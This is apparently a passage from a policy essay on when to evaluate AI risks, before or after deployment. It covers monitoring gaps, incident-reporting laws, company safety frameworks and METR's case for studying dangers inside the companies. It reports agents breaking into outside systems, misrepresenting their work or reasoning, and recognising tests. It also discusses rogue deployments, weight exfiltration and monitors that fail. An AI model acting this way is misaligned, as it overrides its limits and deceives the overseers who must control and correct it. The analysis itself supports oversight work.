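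The method also accounts for part of the result. Strauss and colleagues count all alignment papers as "pre-deployment" and allow each paper only one category. Several papers on sycophancy were classed as alignment and so counted as pre-deployment, although sycophancy matters mostly in use. The study also gives three different names for the OpenAI model that sorted the papers (o3-mini, o4-mini and 4o-mini), which makes the work harder to repeat.

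Two AI models classified only about 15% to 35% of the papers on testing as dealing substantively with what happens after deployment, with similar proportions for companies and universities. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that researchers of all kinds published little about real use. It is weaker evidence that companies neglected it more than universities did, and it can't show what companies studied but didn't publish. *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed version of the study, uses the same papers and cut-off date.

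### What has changed since March 2025

Companies have published a lot about real use since then. OpenAI has studied users in distress, unknown kinds of failure and the accuracy of its own forecasts, and Anthropic has studied disempowerment and the accounts it banned for hacking. An updated count would omit some of the newer work, because Strauss and colleagues exclude system cards, where OpenAI now publishes forecasts of failure rates.

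The complaint that companies don't study real use is therefore out of date, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic, but the complaint about access still holds. Both companies mostly study their own models with their own graders. Nobody outside can repeat the work on the same conversations, so outsiders have no way to find out if a grader misses half of the failures.

Strauss and colleagues propose tiered access to privacy-protected company records of events, the steps the companies' systems took, and the model version involved. Verified academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies and researchers would also get some legal protection, similar to what banks get when they report suspicious transactions.

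The legal protection seems necessary, since few companies will volunteer evidence against themselves. Privacy is a harder problem, because outside access would give more people the chance to misuse private conversations. The closest existing arrangement is Anthropic's 2026 pilot, in which three outside teams saw only summaries and Anthropic still decided which answers to release.

### What people who monitor AI systems say they lack

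When a business builds a product on another company's model, the business knows what its customers did, but even the model's developer sees only part of that activity and may know little about it unless the business shares it. Both companies can have good reasons not to share what they know, because activity logs may contain personal data and contracts may require confidentiality.

This problem comes up repeatedly in Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, the NIST study of monitoring practice. NIST held its three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Rao and colleagues also reviewed 87 papers. They sorted what people said and wrote into six kinds of monitoring:

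- **Functionality:** whether the system still works as intended.
- **Operations:** whether it provides a consistent service.
- **Human factors:** how people interact with it, and whether its outputs are clear and of good quality.
- **Security:** whether it is open to attack or misuse.
- **Compliance:** whether it follows laws and other rules.
- **Large-scale impacts:** how it affects people and society more widely.

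Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers, while security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors may be underexplored. Participants wanted to know, for example, how people change their behaviour as they get used to a system, and whether the users are children or doctors. The number of comments on a topic depends on who attended, so this is only weak evidence, but it is consistent with the small number of papers on persuasion and sycophancy.

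The largest gap, which affects all six kinds, is that practitioners have no trusted standards for what to measure, which tools to use or what to do when they find something odd. They also often lack correct answers to compare a model's outputs with, and some effects show up only after long tracking. Good monitoring is expensive, and participants noted a "lack of incentives to report incidents". Rao and colleagues document these problems but don't try to solve them.

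In one experiment they cite, several teams tried to discover a hidden objective in a model. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without access failed. Training data is different from records of use, but an outsider who can only chat with a model is in a similar position to that team.

### Incident databases and reports of flaws

Anyone can consult public incident databases, such as those run by the OECD, the Partnership on AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They are useful for finding examples and checking whether a kind of failure has happened before. Each database has its own criteria, so their totals aren't comparable, and workshop participants complained that the entries depend heavily on news coverage. The databases will probably include an agent that deletes a famous company's data, but probably not a chatbot that makes thousands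 of people slightly more isolated, because no single case looks like an incident.

Like the screenshots of misbehaving agents that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience collected from X, these databases can't show how often a failure occurs.

Independent testers can also look for flaws in models already on sale. They can do this without private logs, and they may try things the company's own testers didn't. But they often don't know where to send what they find. Software companies have long had procedures for receiving reports of security holes, but participants in the NIST workshops were unsure whether the same channels accept reports about a model's behaviour. Research that Rao and colleagues cite points out that no central body collects such reports. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the person who found it may have to contact each company separately.

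Outside testing is also limited because outsiders usually reach a model through an *API*, a connection that lets their own software send it requests. Strauss and colleagues warn that an API may lack many of the protections in a company's app. A tester might then find a failure that ordinary users would never encounter, or miss one caused by a feature of the app, such as its memory.

### Can old public conversations replace private ones?

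Outsiders can use WildChat to estimate how often a model fails, which they can't do with incident databases. It contains about a million conversations from people who used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to the release of their chats. Williams and colleagues tested whether it could replace OpenAI's private data in a deployment simulation. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in real use.

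The forecasts were surprisingly accurate given that the conversations were two to three years old. They were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. If a failure occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies, an error of 2.44 means a forecast of about 4 or about 24, and an error of 1.75 means about 6 or about 18.

WildChat was less useful for comparing models. It correctly predicted which of two models would be safer for a particular kind of failure in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%.

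Sheahan and Carroll ran a similar test on five OpenAI models, which gives a better idea of how far off a single forecast can be. In their test, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 could mean a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. Forecasts this imprecise can distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but they often can't show whether an update has made a model worse.

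The results may also be worse for anyone other than OpenAI. WildChat's users were talking to ChatGPT, so their requests may resemble OpenAI's traffic more than Anthropic's or Google's, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. OpenAI also generated the replies with all the protections its real users get. An outsider working through the API may not be able to do that, and usually has to wait until the model is available to customers.

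Outsiders can't normally read a model's chain of thought either. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results, rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold in tests by Williams and colleagues, though that difference could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, plausibly because a grader that sees only the confident answer can hardly tell that the model is hiding doubts.

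Agents are the biggest problem. The WildChat conversations in the test contain almost nothing like an agent's long tasks involving files and websites. About two thirds had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll identified the six kinds of failure most connected with agents' work, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. They report errors about 37 times larger for these six than for the rest.

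That number is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold for all misaligned behaviour, since six of the eight kinds are agent-related. They probably averaged the two figures differently, and a few extreme errors may account for much of the 37. Even so, these failures occurred in ChatGPT conversations, and nobody has shown that WildChat can predict how a coding agent will behave.

Unlike private data, public conversations allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

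Such close agreement between two very different tests is encouraging, but it may mean less than it seems to, because any two measures that improve with each new generation of models will rank them in much the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both tests may measure general quality more than rare, dangerous behaviour. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

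### What the law requires

By December 2026, the European Union and California required developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents, and New York was about to do the same. In the table, "signatories" are companies that have signed the EU's code of practice.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Time allowed for a first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for signatories | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
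| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The state |
| Voluntary US framework | Called for by an executive order in June 2026 | None | None |

The EU imposes the broadest duties on developers. Article 55 of its AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Their developers must assess and reduce serious risks, and track and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market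 when the duties began.

The code of practice for general-purpose models explains how a company can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, although the Act still applies to it. Signatories must monitor their models after release, and the code suggests methods such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws, and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. In many cases they must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, but this does not by itself include access to users' conversations.

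The code's deadline for a first report depends on the harm. It is 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

California sets a much higher bar. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI legislation, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

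1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control.
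3. Developers or users lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Suppose a chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide, and the user dies. In the EU, one death that a model directly or indirectly led to can be enough to require a report. California probably wouldn't require one, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it. It probably wouldn't have required Anthropic to report its models' four intrusions into real companies' systems either. The intrusions caused no known deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, and the models didn't deceive Anthropic to escape its controls.

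There is a reasonable case for a narrow definition, because a state office would learn very little from reports of every fact a model invents. A California Assembly analysis describes the aim as tracking "severe or high-risk events". But lawmakers also wrote in the Act that incident reporting makes it possible to monitor AI's effects after deployment, and reports mainly about disasters can't do much of that. Reports of near misses would be more useful for prevention, but California lets companies decide whether to disclose them, except in some cases of deception.

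The public will also learn little from the companies' reports, because California exempts them from its public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary for the legislature and the governor, using anonymised and combined information. Members of the public can submit reports of their own.

SB 53 covers some risks before release. Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year, must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. These reports are confidential too. The law also protects employees who raise concerns (CalMatters, 2025), which may matter when the company holds all the records.

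New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, resembles California's law but gives developers less time to report. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The voluntary US framework lets the federal government examine leading models up to 30 days before release and adds no duty to report what happens afterwards. None of these rules gives outside researchers a right to study production traffic or requires companies to publish how often their models fail.

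### What companies promise

Companies also make commitments in safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In December 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scores 12 of these frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means that the framework doesn't mention a practice, and 100% means that it meets the highest standard. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

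The frameworks are particularly weak on finding new kinds of risk after release. Nine of the 12 scored 10% or less on having a process for this. Meta did best overall, because it describes regular exercises to identify new threats and says it will design tests for them. But its process for adding new risks starts only when a model could carry out a whole threat scenario, so it might miss a model that could help with half of one.

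Stelling and colleagues conclude that Meta was the only company to commit to looking for new risks after release or adding them to its risk assessments. OpenAI and Anthropic made no such commitment, although both search their traffic for unknown failures and misuse. The scores are therefore weak evidence of what a company does, but they show which practices it could stop without breaking a commitment.

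A good score doesn't guarantee good practice either. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top score, 43%, for checking that their safeguards keep working. But Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were off on its human feedback platforms for almost a year, including the months when Stelling and colleagues assessed its framework.

Promises can also become vaguer. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework listed what its monitoring after release would draw on, including misuse incidents, continued testing and updated analysis of threats. The next version mentioned only "post-market monitoring". The company also went from saying that it *would* update its safety arguments after release to saying that it *may* do so "if deemed necessary". Google DeepMind may still do everything it did before, but outsiders can no longer hold it to those specific commitments.

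The assessment involves a lot of judgement, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The assessment is also partly out of date, because Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally and published its reasons at length.

Since January 2026, California's law has required large developers to publish such a framework and follow it, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. They must also publish a justification within 30 days of any material change, so a company that weakened its monitoring commitments, as Google DeepMind did, would probably have to explain why. The law may also discourage companies from making detailed promises, since vague ones are harder to break. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation.

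## Which risks cannot wait until after release?

Incident reports and studies of production traffic begin after something has gone wrong. That is acceptable when a failure does little damage, somebody notices it and the developer can correct it, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. Some harms don't meet those conditions, and others can happen before a model has any outside users.

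### Harm too large to learn from

Gradual release can greatly reduce the number of failures that occur before a company fixes a problem, but the company still learns of the problem from a real failure. That may be tolerable when the failure is a macro that deletes somebody's data, but if the model helps someone spread a dangerous pathogen, the first failure could be catastrophic.

One reply is that disasters often have milder precursors. The agents that broke into real companies in 2026 did limited damage, and Anthropic built new tests based on what they did. This reply works well for accidents with agents, because minor and serious intrusions may begin in much the same way, but it is less convincing for biological weapons. The crucial help might be a single answer in a conversation that no classifier flags, and the first visible sign could be an outbreak. Developers therefore have to test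 whether a model can give such help, and whether its safeguards prevent it, before people use the model.

Caution can also prove unnecessary. In 2019, OpenAI at first released only a weaker version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared a flood of misinformation, a concern that Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* describes as overblown. But a company can end a mistaken delay at any time, while it can't undo a mistaken release that helps someone build a weapon.

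### Models that anyone can download

OpenAI was able to restore an earlier GPT-4o in about a day because ChatGPT conversations ran on computers it controlled. Some developers publish a model's weights, so that anyone can copy the model and run it privately. If OpenAI had published the weights of the flattering version, it could only have released a better one and asked people to switch. It would not have seen most of the conversations, and it could not have banned an abusive user or added a monitor. People with the weights can also train the model further to remove its refusals.

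Supporters of downloadable models can point out that outsiders are able to study them unusually well. Without asking the developer, a researcher can read the chain of thought and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. Downloadable models can also help defend against cyberattacks. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-source model when OpenAI's agents attacked it, because American models' guardrails had hindered its defence, according to a Fortune report linked in Gioino (2026), *'We can't trust them completely'*.

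These benefits are substantial, but none of them lets a developer recall a dangerous model. A sensible compromise is to offer the model through the developer's own service first, study how people use it, and publish the weights later. That would catch many common failures, but it would not show what the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards, so the developer also needs to test a version without them before publishing the weights.

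### Users who have not agreed to a test

People who join a clinical trial learn the known risks, agree to take part and can leave. A ChatGPT user who receives a new version in an A/B test has presumably accepted the terms of service, which is a much weaker form of consent. The users who tried the flattering GPT-4o before its full release had little reason to think they were helping to test its safety.

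An opt-in trial, such as the "alpha" phase that OpenAI promised in 2025 for some updates, would be reasonable for changes like long-term memory or a warmer personality, where the company already has reason to worry about vulnerable people. Companies can reasonably object that all software makers learn from their customers, and that nobody would read a consent form for every small update. Volunteers may also differ from other users, which would make the results less representative. These objections are persuasive for minor changes, but less so for changes that could affect vulnerable people.

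Asking users for consent does not protect other people, such as the software maintainer whom an agent pressured with invented identities. Nobody can get consent from everyone an agent might contact, but companies can at least tell the public what risks they are taking and let outsiders examine their precautions.

### Slow harm with many causes

Suppose that regular chatbot use raises the yearly risk of some mental illness from 1% to 1.1%. Among 800 million users, that would mean 800,000 extra cases a year. Yet even in a randomized trial, researchers would need about 163,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Without random assignment, the result would be hard to interpret no matter how many people they studied. If the people drawn to chatbots already had a 10% higher risk, they would show the same increase even if chatbots had no effect.

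Testing before release is even worse at finding such harm, so this objection doesn't support relying on it instead. But the objection does mean developers need to plan the study before release, because once almost everyone has a feature, no good comparison group is left. A company could give a new memory feature to a random half of a group of volunteers and follow both halves for a year. In the example, the study would need about 326,000 volunteers, or 0.04% of the users, which is very large but not absurd. The volunteers would have to consent, and the company would have to wait a year before giving the feature to the other half.

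### Danger before any release

All these objections concern what happens once people outside the company have a model. METR makes a different one in METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025. Its argument begins with ordinary products. Crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys take place before sale because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, and METR gives three ways in which this could happen:

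- **Theft.** Someone could steal the weights and use the model for harm, or steal research secrets and build another one.
- **Misuse by staff.** Employees could secretly use the model for their own political or practical ends.
- **Harmful action by the model.** An agent with aims its developers did not intend could sabotage research, copy its own weights elsewhere or persuade people to help it. It might do so during training.

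A test just before release comes too late for all three risks. The risk of theft is especially hard to remove later. A company can end the risks from customers' and employees' use by stopping that use, but the weights remain worth stealing for as long as they exist. METR therefore considers training less reversible than either kind of deployment. It compares powerful models with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society requires strong security long before anyone uses them.

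METR also objects to secrecy because people can't prepare for an ability they don't know exists. For example, they may trust a fake photograph if they don't know that a model can produce one that realistic. METR wants companies to forecast what their next models will be able to do, test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and secure the weights before building a more powerful model. It also asks for better monitoring of internal use, public disclosure of dangerous abilities and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It still considers testing before release necessary, but not sufficient.

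### What has happened inside the companies since

The incidents of 2026 support METR most clearly on harmful action by models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the company's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that models inside the companies haven't necessarily had much safety testing, according to Gioino. He also warned that published evaluations may not represent how companies use their models.

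The evidence on the other two dangers is thinner. The contractors who obtained an unauthorised key to Anthropic's models had access for several weeks. The Next Web reports that for about two of those weeks, they could use Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic ended the access on the day it learned of it, and nobody took any model weights. The case shows that people connected to a company can misuse a model it has not generally released, but it did not involve the theft METR fears most.

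Companies also use models for a long time before release, and they never release some of them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was in internal use for at least six weeks before its announcement. Anthropic had no plans to release a somewhat stronger model, "Model 2", but used it heavily for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web reports that Model 2 had not gone through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests. If a company runs those tests only when it plans a release, it may never run them on a model like this.

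By November 2026, the problem had become more urgent. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. It reported that both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders believed the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. One proposal was to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

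In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic also judges that known kinds of misalignment are less likely to cause catastrophic harm when customers use its models than when the company uses them internally. It considers reversible and irreversible internal threats separately and expects its safeguards to prevent both kinds of catastrophe, though it raised its overall estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

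### Could holding a model back make things worse?

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying release could increase risk unless the company also slows development and internal use. Suppose a company uses an AI model to do most of the research on its successor. If the model has harmful aims, it could build them into the successor. By the time the company tests the successor for release, the successor may be able to hide the problem or influence the release decision. Meanwhile, the public and most outside researchers have seen only weaker models, so they are less able to recognise or respond to the danger.

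The essay accepts that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that release could help competitors build dangerous models faster. Its conclusion is tentative, and much depends on whether what outsiders do with a model is more dangerous than what the model does inside the company.

In August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two, so people were still doing much of the work that the essay imagines handing over to AI. That could change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The essay makes a good case against treating a delayed release as a complete safety measure, but its case for releasing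 a model that could help with biological weapons is much weaker.

### What the proposed precautions can achieve

**Release in stages** works best for failures that are common and reversible, because fewer people encounter them before the company notices. It can also partly answer the objection about consent if the first users are volunteers. It does little about harm that takes a year to appear, and nothing about danger from use inside the company. In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to introduce GPT-5.6 customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). That limits who can misuse a model, but employees may already have been using it for weeks.

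**Access for selected users** gives defenders a head start. Anthropic offered organisations $100 million in credits to check their own systems with Mythos Preview. These users know the model is experimental, and they are easier to vet and monitor than the general public. But their use is less likely to reveal how ordinary people will use the model. According to AI Futures Notes, such limited access loses most of the benefits of a full release. The case of the contractors' key shows that people who weren't selected can also get access.

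**Live monitoring** is the only one of these measures that can interrupt a harmful action in progress, so it can help prevent irreversible harm inside and outside the company if it blocks the action before it takes effect. But Gioino reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what its agents were doing to Hugging Face, and Mills's sources describe advanced models that hide or misrepresent their reasoning. A developer also can't monitor people who run a downloaded copy of a model.

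**Study of models used inside the company** most directly addresses METR's argument. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited chains of thought. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR judged that agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become considerably harder to stop in the following months.

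METR designed this assessment to be repeated regularly, whether or not a company was about to release anything. The companies could withdraw without public notice, though, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered poorly supported or not very relevant. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how, in November, the company began giving METR and three other organisations secure workspace on its premises. This gives outsiders a better view of internal risks, but the public must still take much of the evidence on trust.

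OpenAI now accepts much of METR's point about timing. Its *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for models at the "Critical" level, even if the company never planned to deploy them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, with rewards for success. Ideally, the documentation would be a "safety case", a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI admits that AI developers can't yet match that rigour.

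That same month, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI had to weigh the model's increased persistence against unauthorised behaviour. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without permission. The delay could protect customers from the new model, but only measures like the pause could reduce the risk from models still in training.

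### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Drug regulators can accept some uncertainty at approval because a bad reaction usually harms the person who took the drug, and withdrawing the drug prevents new cases. The risks that METR describes are more like those of a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens, because an AI model could break into other companies' systems before it is released.

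Even evidence about a model's ordinary use goes out of date quickly. Someone who became delusional after a year of using GPT-4o could have talked to five or six versions of it, and researchers might not be able to tell which one caused the delusions. But rapid updates also let a company correct a model for everyone within days.

Unlike patients, who don't normally try to cause side effects, some users work hard to make a model fail. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers people who did this for espionage or crime. If one user publishes a successful jailbreak, thousands of others can copy it the same day. The failure rate in the first month of use may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate in the second, even if the model hasn't changed.

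Researchers running drug trials often hide from patients whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, because that knowledge can affect the result. An AI model, unlike a drug, may itself recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better in the institute's hacking exercise because of improved training or because they recognised the test. A larger test would not settle that question if the models recognised that test too.

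### When to look for each kind of risk

In the table, "before" means before a model does any real work, including work for its developer's own staff. "Both" means each stage can provide evidence that the other can't.

| Kind of risk | When to study it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or other mass-casualty weapons | Before, with monitoring afterwards | One success could kill many people, and no update would undo it |
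| Theft of the weights | Before, starting in training | Withdrawing the model doesn't recover a stolen copy |
| Dangerous abilities in a downloadable model | Before | The developer can't recall copies or see how people use them |
| Agents that exceed their instructions | Both | Early tests can prevent serious damage, but real tasks reveal obstacles that testers did not imagine |
| Misuse for fraud, hacking or propaganda | Both | Red teams can test the safeguards, and investigators can learn what criminals actually want |
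| Flattery and other obvious faults | Both | Tests are cheap, and a company can quickly correct what they miss |
| Rare mistakes with reversible effects | Mainly after | Finding them in advance may take millions of conversations, and users can recover from them |
| Delusions and emotional dependence | Both | Long simulated conversations give some warning, but only real use shows the effect on a person's life |
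| Slow harm with many causes | After, with a study planned before | Researchers need months of data and a comparison group |
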